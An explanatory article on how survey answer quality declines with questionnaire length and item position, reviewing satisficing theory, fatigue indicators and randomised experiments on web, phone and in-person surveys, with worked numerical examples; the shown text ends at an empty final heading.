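# Questionnaire length, item position and the decline of answer quality with fatigue

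## What does it mean for answers to decline, and how is the decline measured?

Respondent fatigue is a fall in the effort or care that people put into their answers as questions accumulate. The term covers any such fall, whether it comes from tiredness, boredom or a learned shortcut. It is an old worry in survey research because many questionnaires are very long. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, mention two common personality inventories with 240 and 338 items. If people stop thinking somewhere around the middle of such an inventory, much of the data it collects is noise.

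In an invented but ordinary case, a woman answers 100 items on a screen at home. At item 5 she reads a statement about how she handles disagreements at work, remembers two recent arguments, decides that she usually gives way, and picks "agree" over "strongly agree" because of one exception. This takes nine seconds. Item 95 is about planning her weekends. She reads half of it, sees the five-point scale she has used ninety-four times, and clicks "agree" after three seconds. A text box then appears for her to explain why, and she types "just do". If the box had appeared after item 5, she might have written two sentences about the arguments.

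The respondent's way of answering has changed, but it's hard to say how much of the change is for the worse. She knows the scale by now and needs less time for it, and perhaps she really does plan her weekends. The researcher has only a rating of 4, a response time of three seconds and two typed words to judge by.

The same problem turns up at work with reasoning prompts, which require people to state their reasons before a decision tool accepts their decision. When an AI system makes the recommendations, these prompts are meant to guard against overreliance, which is accepting a wrong recommendation. No known study has measured what happens to people's reasons when they must give one for each of many AI-assisted decisions in a day, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys.

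### Length, position and earlier surveys

Talk of "long surveys" tends to run together total length, item position and the number of surveys a person has taken before.

Total length is the number of questions, or minutes, in the whole questionnaire. Item position is the number of questions, or minutes, that come before a given question. Item 10 has the same position in a 20-item questionnaire as in a 200-item one, though respondents who expect 200 items may pace themselves differently from the start. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes a 2021 Austrian experiment on total length that compared the full European Social Survey questionnaire, estimated at 50 minutes, with a version of about 35 minutes. An experiment on position would keep the same questions but change where one of them appears.

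The two kinds of evidence need not agree. In *Effects of questionnaire length*, Sandelin (2022) reviews earlier work and reports larger measurement error for questions near the end, but calls the effect of total length in web surveys less certain. Part of the confusion is that many studies of length look at whether people agree to take part. Several found no relationship when people had not been told how long the survey was, while others found that announcing a longer time lowered response rates. The effect of announced length concerns people's expectations and has little to do with how they answer questions late in the survey.

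Experience with earlier surveys is separate from position in the current one, since a person can be at item 1 of a short questionnaire and have answered the same questions five times before. Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers caused by having taken part in earlier surveys. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues studied it with a randomised experiment over six rounds of a German online panel, testing whether low-effort answers became more or less common. Experience sampling repeats questionnaires more often, prompting people to answer a short one several times a day for days or weeks. A day of reasoning prompts seems to resemble experience sampling at least as much as it resembles one long questionnaire.

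### Satisficing, careless responding and burden

Response quality is how far an answer reflects real thought and the person's true position. The most influential account of how it declines comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who proposed it in 1991 and restated it in a later review, *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999). He writes that a careful answer takes four steps. The respondent, like the woman at item 5, works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the options.

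Satisficing is giving an answer that is good enough to move on without doing all the work a careful answer requires. Krosnick borrowed the word from Herbert Simon. In the weak form, people still go through every step, but less thoroughly. They might recall one argument instead of two, or stop at the first option that seems reasonable. In the strong form, they skip the memory search and the judgment. They glance at the question and pick something that looks defensible, such as the midpoint, "agree" or "don't know". Effort varies along a continuum from full effort to strong satisficing, and most of what researchers call declining quality probably happens somewhere along it.

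Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. A task can be difficult because the wording is hard, the facts are hard to recall, the respondent is distracted or the interviewer reads too fast. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and already having an opinion on it. He lists the topic's personal importance, the respondent's belief that the survey will have useful consequences, and fatigue as influences on motivation.

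A late question need not be harder than an early one, and the respondent is no less able than she was twenty minutes earlier. So if the theory predicts a decline, it does so mainly through motivation, and it allows exceptions. An easy question about something she cares about could get a full answer at any position. Not every shortcut becomes more common as the questionnaire goes on, either. People tend to favour the first options on a rating scale, but in a 1974 study that Krosnick cites, this tendency was no stronger late in the questionnaire.

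Careless responding is answering with little or no regard to what the question says. Welz and Alfons adopt a definition in which careless respondents "are not basing their response on the item content", which can happen unintentionally, for instance through misunderstanding. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, place it at the extreme end of satisficing. They also distinguish it from social desirability bias, where people deliberately choose a flattering answer and so must have read the question. They report prevalence estimates from 3% to 46%, with 8% to 12% typical in research samples. Much of that variation must come from differences in detection criteria. In their own study of 1,112 Turkish students, 126 failed an item that told them to choose "Neutral". That gives a rate for the whole questionnaire, but a single check can't show whether those students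 stopped paying attention partway through or had never been paying attention.

Respondent burden is what the survey demands of respondents. Official statisticians often measure it in minutes and questions, according to a European Survey Research Association conference session description, *Innovations in the conceptualization, measurement, and reduction of respondent burden*. Yan and Williams (2022), in *Response Burden*, instead treat it as respondents' own evaluation of those demands throughout the survey. Under either definition, burden may or may not lead people to satisfice, since someone can find a questionnaire a nuisance and still answer every item properly.

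### The indicators

Researchers cannot directly observe how respondents think, so they infer answer quality from indirect signs. Each sign can result from careless answering, but it can also appear when a respondent answers carefully.

**Response time.** Speeding is answering faster than the question could be read and considered. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, describe a common rule that sets the limit at 2 seconds per item, so anyone who finishes a page of 20 items in under 40 seconds is flagged. They prefer timing single pages to timing the whole survey, because someone who rushes through half of it and then takes a break will have an unremarkable total. The rule catches people who can't have read the items, but it misses the woman who went from nine seconds to three, whose case is more typical. She may have sped up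 through practice, or because the later item was shorter. Welz and Alfons warn that times can drop suddenly even among attentive people when item lengths differ.

Eye-tracking measures attention somewhat more directly, but its results are ambiguous in the same way. In *Integrating eye-tracking into psychometric research*, Casella, Borghesi and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 psychology students filling in a 44-item and a 134-item personality questionnaire a week apart. They compared the first five items, five from the middle and the last five, and measured only how people looked at the answer scale, since the item texts varied too much in length. Total looking time and pupil size fell in both questionnaires, but typically between the beginning and the middle, and then levelled off. The same pattern appears when people get used to a format. Alongside fatigue, the researchers mention growing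 familiarity and habituation, which is a weaker reaction to a prompt after seeing it many times.

**Item nonresponse** means leaving a single question unanswered while continuing with the survey. Researchers often look at "don't know" answers together with blanks, and Krosnick cites several studies in which such answers became more common late in a questionnaire. He also notes that people can have honest reasons for giving them, such as being torn, not understanding the question, or thinking they would have to know much more before they could claim an opinion. But when interviewers press people who chose "no opinion" to answer anyway, their answers are valid and predict other things about them, so at least some had a view and avoided the effort of working it out. A web form that requires an answer to every question will show no item nonresponse, even if people answer carelessly.

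**Straightlining**, or giving the same rating to every item in a list or grid, is the easiest sign of decline to count. Krosnick reports that undifferentiated ratings are more frequent toward the end of questionnaires. Many analysts delete straightliners, but Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, argue that this is a logical error because low effort isn't the only cause. For example, a teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. In a life-satisfaction scale from the 2006 US Health and Retirement Study, deleting everyone with identical answers would remove 1,198 people, or 16.4% of the sample, many of whom may have been satisfied with their lives.

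Their argument has a counterintuitive consequence, which a little arithmetic brings out. They model the answer a sincere person forms in her head as

X = λη + ε

where η is her true position, λ is how well the question captures it (its validity) and ε is random error. She then reports whichever response category X falls into. In their simulation of the life-satisfaction scale, λ is 0.8, the error has a standard deviation of 0.7, and any X above 1 lands in the top category. A very satisfied person with η = 2 therefore has an X of 1.6 on average. Random error will push her below 1 on about one item in five, so her chance of giving the top answer to all five items is roughly 34%. Now halve the error, which means writing better questions. The chance goes up to about 80%. She has become a straightliner because the survey improved.

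The usual protection is to mix in items worded in the opposite direction, or to count runs of identical answers only across items on different subjects, as Bowling and colleagues recommend. Even then, one different answer can distort the count. Twenty answers of "strongly disagree" make a run of twenty, but a single "disagree" in the middle breaks it. Some researchers therefore use the standard deviation of a person's answers, which that one "disagree" raises only from 0 to 0.22, out of a maximum of about 2.

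**Length of written answers.** Some surveys use probes, questions that ask people to explain an answer they have just given. Counting the words in these explanations is easy, and a drop from two sentences to two words may suggest that quality is declining. But a short answer such as "no car" can be complete, and a long one can be padding. It matters more whether the explanation is relevant to the answer it explains, and someone has to read it to judge that.

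**"No" to filter questions.** A filter question determines whether follow-up questions are asked, so answering "no" shortens the survey. Respondents can work this out after a few rounds. A falling share of "yes" answers may therefore mean that people are trying to finish sooner, or equally that the later filters ask about rarer things, and any single "no" may be true. To tell the difference, a researcher needs outside records to check the answers against, or a comparison group who get all the filters before any follow-ups and so can't yet know that a "yes" leads to more questions.

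**Inconsistent answers** are answers that contradict each other, such as agreement with both a statement and its opposite. Across seven studies that Krosnick summarises, an average of 22% of people agreed with both. Contradictions are stronger evidence of poor answers than speed is, though a respondent may have missed a "not" or may hold a mixed view. It is also hard to tell from them when quality declined. If one answer is at item 12 and the other at item 88, the contradiction doesn't show which of the two was the bad one.

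A re-analysis by Welz and Alfons of a 300-item personality test, taken online by about 21,000 people, shows how badly these signs can disagree. Their new method estimates the item at which a person's answers stop fitting the expected pattern or start repeating. At its least strict setting, it flagged 856 people, with estimated changes ranging from item 15 to item 294 and averaging near item 148. Two older consistency checks flagged 140 and 284 people, and only 11 people were on both lists. Some disagreement is expected because the new method detects changes, so it misses people who were careless throughout. It also has difficulty detecting people who click at random, and the original researcher had already removed 1,455 straightliners from the data. Not everyone it flagged had got worse. One respondent seems to have answered haphazardly up to item 63 and attentively after that. A decline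 on one indicator and none on another is therefore not necessarily a contradiction.

### Why early and late questions are hard to compare

A difference in these indicators between the first ten and last ten questions of an ordinary survey is weak evidence of fatigue. The two sets of questions differ in content. The respondents also differ, because the least willing have dropped out by the end; Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite earlier research in which longer online surveys had higher break-off rates. Practice also speeds up everyone who remains.

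Randomising the order deals with the first of these. Suppose a survey asks people to describe their last visit to a doctor, at position 5, and how they chose their pharmacy, at position 95. The doctor question gets 20 words on average and the pharmacy question gets 8, an apparent loss of 60%. Now let a coin toss decide, for each respondent, which question comes early and which comes late. The (invented) averages might be these:

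| | At position 5 | At position 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor question | 20 words | 17 words |
| Pharmacy question | 10 words | 8 words |

In the first column, the pharmacy question gets 10 fewer words even when it comes early, so that difference is due to content. Across the rows, each question loses 2 or 3 words when it comes late, which is the effect of position. Content therefore accounts for 10 words of the original 12-word gap, and position accounts for the other 2.

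Drop-out requires a further correction, because everyone who starts answers at position 5 but only the stayers answer at position 95. Suppose 1,000 people begin in each order and 200 in each quit before the end. If the quitters wrote 10 words about the doctor at position 5 and the stayers wrote 22.5, the early average is still 20. The late average of 17 comes only from stayers, so it should be compared with 22.5, which gives a loss of 5.5 words instead of 3. This correction assumes that the same sort of people quit under both orders, which a researcher should check, since a tedious opening question could drive different people away.

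The effect of practice is harder to remove, because it builds up with position just as fatigue does. If people answer the same question in six seconds when it comes early and four seconds when it comes later, we can tell from a randomised order that position caused the difference, but not whether the faster answers are worse.

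## Do questions near the end of a web questionnaire get poorer answers?

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) arranged a web questionnaire's blocks of related questions in random order. People answered the later questions faster, wrote less in the text boxes and varied their ratings less within grids. Revilla and Hoehne, summarizing the study, add that respondents left more questions blank near the end.

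The random order rules out differences in content as an explanation, but practice might explain the speed. Practice explains the short texts and the blanks less convincingly, since knowing how a text box works doesn't give people less to say. They may also learn, however, that a two-word answer is enough to get to the next page.

Galesic and Bosnjak also varied the announced length of their survey, which ran in Croatia with people who had opted in. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that 75% of those told to expect 10 minutes started the survey, compared with 65% of those told 20 and 62% of those told 30. Fewer people also finished as the announced length increased. The least patient people had probably left before the late questions, so the answers to those questions may look better than they otherwise would have.

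Since a fast, brief answer may still be a good one, it helps to ask something that has a right answer.

### Three questions with right answers

Chernesky, Voia and Huynh (2026), in *I Am So Tired! I Don’t Know What to Do!*, randomly varied the position of three standard financial literacy questions in an online survey about cash and payments that the Bank of Canada ran in November 2020. The questionnaire had about 50 questions and took roughly 20 minutes. All three questions appeared near the beginning for 1,946 people and near the end for another 1,946. One asks whether $100 in a savings account at 2% interest will grow to more than $102 in five years. Another asks what happens to your buying power if your savings earn 1% while prices rise by 2%. The last is a true-or-false statement that a single company's stock is usually safer than a mutual fund. Each question also offers "don't know"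 as an answer.

| Question | Correct, early → late | Wrong, early → late | "Don't know", early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 90.5% → 82.4% | 6.2% → 9.2% | 3.3% → 8.4% |
| Inflation | 69.3% → 64.1% | 22.8% → 20.8% | 7.9% → 15.2% |
| Risk | 70.3% → 55.2% | 6.7% → 7.4% | 23.1% → 37.4% |

The 5% to 15% loss reported in the abstract is in percentage points. As a share of the early scores, the losses are about 9%, 8% and 21%. The table uses survey weights to bring the sample closer to the Canadian population. In the unweighted counts, the losses are smaller, at about 7, 3 and 11 points. Both sets of losses are large for a 20-minute questionnaire.

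Random clicking can't have caused most of the decline in correct answers. About 41% of the late group would have had to choose at random among the three options to bring correct answers on the risk question down to 55%, and that would have raised wrong answers to about 18%. Instead, wrong answers stayed at 7% and "don't know" answers increased.

Many of the people who chose "don't know" when the question came late could probably have worked out the answer, or at least had a hunch that was better than chance. Blind guessers get a true-or-false question right half the time, so if these people would only have been guessing when the question came early, their switch to "don't know" would have reduced wrong answers as much as correct ones, but only correct answers fell.

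Chernesky and colleagues explain this with a threshold. Trying to answer takes mental effort, and more of it when a person is tired or bored. Each person has a limit above which they won't try. Suppose trying takes 3 units of effort early in the survey and 5 late. Someone with a limit of 2 gives up in both positions, and someone with a limit of 6 tries in both. Position only affects people in between, such as someone with a limit of 4, who tries early but gives up late. In Krosnick's terms, these people move to strong satisficing.

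The effect was smaller among the better educated. When the three questions came near the end, people who had only finished high school got 0.33 fewer right on average, while university graduates got about 0.16 fewer. The researchers suggest that graduates know the concepts better and so need less effort, which fits Krosnick's point about ability. They also name women and certain age groups as more affected, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the difference between men and women was only marginally significant and most differences between age groups were not significant.

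The researchers checked the randomisation with a question that everyone got in the middle of the survey, about how much cash they had on them. The two groups reported nearly the same average, $123 and $118, so they seem comparable, and position very likely caused the difference in their other answers. It is less certain that tiredness is the reason. The late group had spent most of the survey reporting their own habits, where there are no wrong answers, and then got a short test. Some of them may have been unwilling to switch rather than tired.

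### More than 300 items and no visible loss

Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022), in *Stop With the Questions Already!*, tested whether answers get worse late in a long questionnaire. They ran two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, and randomly placed a set of scales at the beginning or end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited an informant, who described the participant's personality, attitudes and behaviour. In the second experiment, 94% of the informants were romantic partners.

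If people answer scales at the end of a questionnaire carelessly, their self-descriptions should agree less with their partners' reports. The researchers compared scales placed at the beginning and at the end on this agreement, and on whether they related to other measures as expected. The scales performed similarly in both positions.

This is better evidence about quality than a count of seconds or words, because it checks people's answers against someone else's knowledge of them. But experiments of this size could have missed a modest decline. Suppose participants were split evenly between the two positions, and self-ratings and informant ratings on one scale correlated at 0.50 when it came early (an invented but plausible figure). The late correlation would have to drop below about 0.29 in the first experiment, or 0.35 in the second, for the difference to be statistically significant.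 If 10% of people filled in the late scale without reading it, and their answers had about the same average and spread as everyone else's, the correlation would fall only to about 0.45. Several scales together can reveal smaller differences than one can, so the true limits are somewhat tighter. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence against a general collapse in quality than against careless answering by a minority.

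There is some evidence of such a minority. In *Will the questions ever end?*, Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021) followed individuals through a questionnaire and reported that carelessness increases along the way. Welz and Alfons cite an estimate from that work that an online questionnaire should have at most 176 items if at least 90% of participants are to answer no more than 20% of the items carelessly.

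That is compatible with the finding that scales work just as well after 300 items. At 176 items, the rule allows up to 35 careless answers from anyone, and more than 35 from one person in ten. The limit depends on the most careless tenth of respondents, whereas a correlation with informants' reports averages over everybody. A long questionnaire can therefore exceed the limit and still produce usable scales, as long as most people keep reading.

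### A slide or a sudden stop

It therefore matters whether everyone's answers get a little worse or a few people stop trying altogether. Welz and Alfons assume that some people stop trying suddenly, and they designed their method to detect this.

The method starts with a neural network called an autoencoder. For the 300-item personality test, the network compresses each person's answers into 30 numbers, one for each aspect of personality that the test measures, and then tries to rebuild all 300 answers from those 30 numbers. This works well when answers hang together, as when someone who says she worries a lot also says she is often tense. It works badly when the answers are random. The error for person *i* on item *j* is

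RE = ((x − x̂) / (L − 1))²

where x is the actual answer, x̂ is the rebuilt one and L is the number of answer options. On a five-point scale, someone who picks 5 where the network expects 4 gets an error of (1/4)², or about 0.06. If the network expected 2, the error is (3/4)², or about 0.56. One such error means little, since people do have odd traits. A long stretch of them suggests that the person has stopped answering the questions.

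The autoencoder can miss people who click in a neat pattern, so the method also records the length of the longest repeating pattern that each answer belongs to. In the sequence 1-3-1-3-1-3, each answer scores 6. Then, at every item, a statistical test compares the averages of both series before and after that point. If the largest difference passes a strict threshold, the method takes the item where it occurs as the onset of carelessness.

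In simulations with 500 artificial respondents, when the method found an onset, its estimate was on average only two or three items away from the true one. It missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the careless respondents, and more than half of those who picked answers at random. It also failed to detect people who lapsed and then recovered.

On the real data, the average onset stayed close to the middle of the test however strict the threshold was. Turning points scattered evenly over the whole test would also average about 150, so this result doesn't show that people tend to give up about halfway, or that there is a common breaking point that a designer could stop just short of. The true average may be earlier, because in the simulations the method caught late onsets more often than early ones.

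The average time spent per item can decline smoothly even when each person stops reading suddenly, if people stop at different items. In an invented example, 100 people answer 100 items. Eighty spend 8 seconds on every item. The other twenty also start at 8 seconds, but each later stops reading and drops to 2 seconds. Five do so at item 21, five at item 41, five at item 61 and five at item 81.

| Items | People who have stopped reading | Average time | Median time |
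|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0 | 8.0 s | 8 s |
| 21–40 | 5 | 7.7 s | 8 s |
| 41–60 | 10 | 7.4 s | 8 s |
| 61–80 | 15 | 7.1 s | 8 s |
| 81–100 | 20 | 6.8 s | 8 s |

The average answer time falls in even steps, by 15% in total, even though none of the hundred people in the example tires gradually. The median stays the same because the typical person hasn't changed. If everyone had instead sped up gradually from 8 seconds to 6.8, the averages could be identical, but the median would fall too and no one would answer in 2 seconds.

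If some respondents suddenly stop answering carefully, four fifths of the answers to item 100 are still as good as earlier ones, and a researcher who can find where the carelessness begins can treat the rest as missing data, as Welz and Alfons recommend. If quality declines gradually, every late answer is a little less trustworthy, and there is no separate set of bad answers to remove.

Galesic and Bosnjak found that later answers were faster, shorter and more uniform on average, which could mean that a few people stopped reading or that many people made less effort. The Canadian results are harder to explain by a few people who stopped reading. In the personality data, the highest estimate of people who changed partway is 3.8%, and the original researcher had removed another 6.5% for straightlining, for a total of about 10% over 300 items. In the Canadian survey, the risk question lost 15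 points within about 50 questions. The comparison is rough because the surveys and the people differ, but it suggests that a good part of the Canadian loss came from people who were still reading and decided that this question was too much trouble.

### An interview in which people drew apart

In an older British experiment, Burchell and Marsh (1992), *The effect of questionnaire length on survey response*, answers to open questions changed little on average when the questions came later, but varied more between people. The experiment used the pilot for a large study of work and unemployment. In early 1987, interviewers questioned 300 adults at home, typically for about an hour and a half. They asked why unemployment was high in Britain and what sort of people had difficulty finding a job. Half the respondents got these open questions after a median of 37 minutes and the other half after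 73 minutes. The same closed questions came just before them in both positions, so the immediate context didn't differ.

The researchers counted the separate points in each person's answers. The early group made 5.01 on average and the late group 5.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 fewer points in the late group to 0.7 more, so the late position is unlikely to reduce the number of points by more than about 4%.

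The late answers were apparently no more careless, either. Conservative voters were more likely than Labour voters to explain unemployment by the failings of individuals, and careless answers should make such differences smaller. Burchell and Marsh compared the links between voting and 17 kinds of explanation when the questions came early and when they came late. None of the 17 links differed significantly between the two positions. Seven were stronger early and ten were stronger late.

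The variance unexpectedly rose from 3.28 early in the interview to 4.84 late, because some people had more to say later on and others had less. Burchell and Marsh think that the interviewer leads the conversation at first and unintentionally signals how many reasons are enough, and that after an hour respondents feel more at ease and talk as much or as little as they like. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment didn't test it.

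### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define "early" differently. The early group in the British interviews had already been talking for 37 minutes, nearly twice as long as the entire Canadian questionnaire took. If most of the decline happens in the first half hour, it had already happened in both British groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

The very beginning of a questionnaire may also be a poor baseline. Burchell and Marsh cite Frank Andrews's 1984 analysis of many surveys, in which measurement quality was low for roughly the first 25 items, improved, and then declined again after about 100. People may need a few questions to get used to the task. If so, the experiments by Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone compared tired respondents with respondents who were still getting used to it, and scales in the middle might have received better answers than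 scales at the beginning or end.

The presence of an interviewer probably matters more. The British interviewers were told to follow up with phrases like "What other reasons?", and it is awkward to refuse to answer someone sitting in your living room. Nobody follows up on a web form. Burchell and Marsh point out that in a 1974 experiment in which students filled in questionnaires by themselves, open questions did get fewer answers when they came late. Galesic and Bosnjak's respondents, who were also on their own, wrote less when open questions came late. Typing a reason into a web form is more like answering in these two studies than in the British interviews.

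Questions also differ in how much effort they take. Most people can say whether they like parties without much thought, even at item 300. Working out what inflation does to savings is harder, and respondents to the Canadian survey could avoid the work by answering "don't know". On the threshold account, every question takes more effort when it comes late, but a rating about oneself may still take so little that nearly everyone answers it properly. This could explain why answer quality fell more in a 20-minute survey than in a questionnaire of more than 300 items. The account fits less well with the result for the interest question, which is supposed to be the easiest of the three but lost more correct answers than the inflation question did.

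The samples also differ in patience. The British interviewers recorded 257 refusals while getting their 300 interviews, and up to 44% of the refusals may have been about time, from "no time" to being in the middle of something. Participants in *Stop With the Questions Already!* had to persuade another person, usually a partner, to fill in a questionnaire about them. People who would have lost interest by item 50 are unlikely to have taken part, so both null results may apply more to willing respondents than to the general public.

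## How much is lost in interviews that last for hours?

Household surveys in poorer countries often run longer than the hour and a half that the British interviews took, and they mostly ask for facts, such as what the family ate, what it owns and whom it gave money to. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting*, measured how people's answers to such questions change late in an interview. They built an experiment into the surveys for a trial of cash grants in rural Liberia and Malawi, where interviewers questioned about 5,600 people in person, most of them twice. The interviews averaged about 2.5 hours. Nearly nine in ten respondents were women, and respondents had four years of schooling on average.

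Every interview opened with the same sections on the household and its farm, which took about 77 minutes. Three modules of 22 or 23 minutes each followed. One included assets, savings, credit and transfers (money or gifts that pass between households), another included spending on food and other goods, and the third included recent shocks to the household. Each respondent got the modules in one of the six possible orders, chosen at random.

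### Using the random order instead of the clock

The survey software recorded when each section began, but comparing people who reached the food questions after 90 minutes with people who reached them after 150 could have hidden the effect of fatigue. A family that grows several crops gets more questions about farming, so it reaches the food section later. It may also eat a wider range of food, so its late answers could be longer than other people's early ones.

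Jeong and colleagues therefore used the assigned order as an instrument, which is a random factor that affects the answers only by changing the elapsed time. The calculation uses only the differences in time that the random order produced. With two orders, the estimate is the difference in reported transfers divided by the difference in time. The questions about transfers started on average 24 minutes (0.4 hours) later in one order than in another. If people reported 0.08 fewer transfers in the later position (a figure chosen to match the study's estimate), the loss would be 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2 transfers per hour. The real analysis combines all six orders.

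The main weakness is the assumption that the order of the modules affects answers only by changing how late in the interview each question is asked. If questions about recent shocks reminded people of relatives who had sent them money, their answers about transfers would also depend on whether the shocks module came first.

### Shorter lists and smaller sums

In open lists, where respondents could name as many items as they liked, an extra hour usually cut the number they named. The fall was 26% for purchases on credit, 27% for transfers received and 28% for membership of village savings and loan associations, but 64% for transfers given. Membership of another kind of savings club didn't fall.

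In fixed lists, the interviewer asked about each item on a set list (about 36 items for food). The losses per hour were 10% for livestock (marginally significant), 12% for food, 15% for other everyday purchases and 19% for shocks. Lists of farm tools, durable goods, savings, loans and contributions to public goods showed no significant loss.

Jeong and colleagues describe this result as respondents being 10–19% more likely to report nothing for an item. In their figures, however, 10–19% is the fall in the number of items people did report, and the rise in blanks is smaller. On average, people reported 20.3% of the foods on the list, and an extra hour lowered that by 2.5 percentage points. They therefore reported about 6.4 foods instead of 7.3, which is 12% fewer, but left only about 3% more blanks.

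Reported food spending fell by 25% per hour, twice as steeply as the number of foods reported. Some of this fall comes from omitted foods, which count as zero spending. But if those foods had cost average amounts, leaving them out would have lowered reported spending by only about 12%. Jeong and colleagues suggest that tired respondents also give lower amounts for the foods they do mention.

All of these losses are for a full hour, but the random order moved a section by about half an hour at most. Average starting times for the spending questions differed by at most 24 minutes, so the loss within the range the experiment tested was closer to 10% than 25%. The researchers found that a straight line fit their data fairly well, but the hourly figures are still extrapolations.

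Even the earliest module in the experiment began more than an hour into the interview, so these losses come on top of whatever respondents had already stopped reporting by then. This weakens one explanation for the British result, that most of the decline happens in the first half hour. For lists of facts, at least, the decline seems to continue well into the second hour.

We can't tell from the experiment whether losses were smaller in fixed lists because reading out the items helps tired people remember. The researchers asked about food only with a fixed list and about transfers only with an open question, and people may find it easier to remember what they eat than whom they gave money to. To separate the effect of format from that of topic, a survey would have to ask about transfers in both formats and assign respondents to one or the other at random.

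### The people at the bottom of the list

Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2020), in *Are We Done Yet*, studied repetition within a module that took only about 18 minutes and began about 20 minutes into the interview. In northern Ghana in 2019, one person in each household described the work of every member aged 14 or over. The interviewer asked whether each member had worked in the past year, what their main job was, how much time it took and what it paid. The interviewer then asked about a second job, with the same follow-ups. After describing one or two relatives, respondents could easily see that mentioning a job led to more questions.

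Respondents described themselves first, and the interviewer then asked about their relatives in random order. The analysis covered 4,252 relatives, who had an average of 0.74 reported jobs each. Each place further down the order reduced this by 0.016 jobs, or 2.2%. Because the order was random, people lower down can't have worked less on average, so respondents must have been leaving jobs out. Second jobs were the most likely to be left out. With each place, the chance that a relative had at least one reported job fell by 1.3%, while the chance of at least two fell by 4.6%.

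An ordinary survey would ask about people in the order the respondent first listed them. To estimate how many jobs such a survey would miss, Ambler and colleagues used their model to predict the number of jobs reported for each relative, first with the effect of order removed and then with that original order. The predictions averaged 0.806 and 0.742 jobs per relative, a loss of 7.9%.

If respondents left out the same share of everyone's jobs, comparisons between groups would survive. But they tend to list young people late: those aged 14 to 24 came 1.4 places after those aged 35 to 59. Women came only 0.2 places later than men, but each place reduced their reported jobs by 3.1%, compared with 1.2% for men, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. A version of the model that allows for these differences gives the following averages:

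| Group | Jobs per person without fatigue | Jobs per person with fatigue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.833 | 0.750 | 10.0% |
| Men | 0.772 | 0.731 | 5.3% |
| Age 14–24 | 0.493 | 0.444 | 10.0% |
| Age 25–34 | 1.083 | 0.955 | 11.9% |
| Age 35–59 | 1.238 | 1.212 | 2.1% |

Without fatigue, women average 0.061 more jobs than men. With fatigue, the difference shrinks to 0.019, and an analyst might well conclude that men and women have about the same number. Interviewing more households wouldn't help, since respondents would leave out women's jobs in those households too. Asking about relatives in random order would stop young people's jobs from being missed because of their place on the list, but respondents would still leave out more of women's jobs than men's at any given place.

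The researchers think respondents may see the work of women and young people as less important, and so less worth answering more questions about. Tired interviewers could also have caused some of the loss, but the loss was no steeper in interviews later in the day, and the follow-up questions were the same regardless of who had the job.

A similar bias could affect trials of aid programmes. Households that receive cash have more purchases and possessions to report, and so more to leave out, which means answers to late questions might understate the effect of the cash. Jeong and colleagues looked for this bias in their own trial but had too little data to tell whether it was present.

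The Ghanaian module resembles a day of reasoning prompts more than most long questionnaires do, because it repeats the same few questions. But respondents could avoid those questions by not reporting a job, while a worker who must give a reason for every decision could save effort only by putting less into the reasons.

### Why one experiment has two headline figures

*Assessing Response Fatigue in Phone Surveys* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2021) found a loss in a much shorter interview. In December 2020, the researchers surveyed 1,109 mothers in rural Ethiopia by phone, with a median interview length of 26 minutes. The mothers answered 17 yes-or-no questions about what they had eaten the day before, and the researchers counted how many of ten food groups they had eaten from. A random half got these questions near the start, and the other half got them about 15 minutes later.

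Jeong and colleagues summarize the loss in this experiment as 8–17%, while a review of phone survey methods, *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, gives it as 28%. Both figures are in the original abstract, but they measure different things. Mothers who got the questions late reported 0.25 fewer food groups, a loss of 8.4% from an average of about 3. The loss was 17% among mothers older than the median age of 29, so "8–17%" is not a margin of error around a single result. The 28% is the fall in the share of mothers who reported at least four food groups.

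A small fall in an average can accompany a large fall in the number of people who reach a threshold. In a hypothetical survey, 100 mothers report three food groups on average, and 29 of them report four or more. If 25 of the mothers each forgot one group, the average would drop from 3 to 2.75, or about 8%. If eight of those 25 had originally reported exactly four groups, the number reporting four or more would drop from 29 to 21, or about 28%.

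Four groups isn't the usual threshold, either. The standard measure of minimum dietary diversity for women requires five, and Abay and colleagues found no significant effect there. The review describes the 28% as a decrease in "minimum dietary diversity", which could mislead anyone who knows the standard definition. Percentages also exaggerate the differences between foods. Reports of animal foods and reports of fruit and vegetables both fell by 8.6 percentage points when the questions came late, but this was a 40% drop for animal foods and an 11% drop for fruit and vegetables, because far fewer mothers ate animal foods to begin with.

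The 8.4% is the best single figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. As a check, the researchers compared mothers' answers to questions about their children's diets, which came at the same point in the interview for everyone, and found no significant difference. The published article, *Respondent fatigue reduces dietary diversity scores reported from mobile phone surveys* (2022), calls its analyses exploratory because the study hadn't been registered. That matters most for the results by age and other characteristics, which involved several groups.

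A loss of 8.4% in 15 minutes is much faster than the 12% per hour for foods in Liberia and Malawi. Abay and colleagues point out that an interviewer on the phone can't see when someone is tiring and so can't suggest a break, and that children may interrupt. *Measuring consumption over the phone*, an experiment in urban Ethiopia, supports the idea that the phone matters. It randomly assigned households to phone or in-person interviews, and signs of fatigue appeared early in the phone interviews but not in the in-person ones. Jeong and colleagues also found a steeper loss for food in their phone interviews, even though those respondents already knew the questions. They take this as a sign that mental effort plays a part.

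### An hour later and almost the same answers

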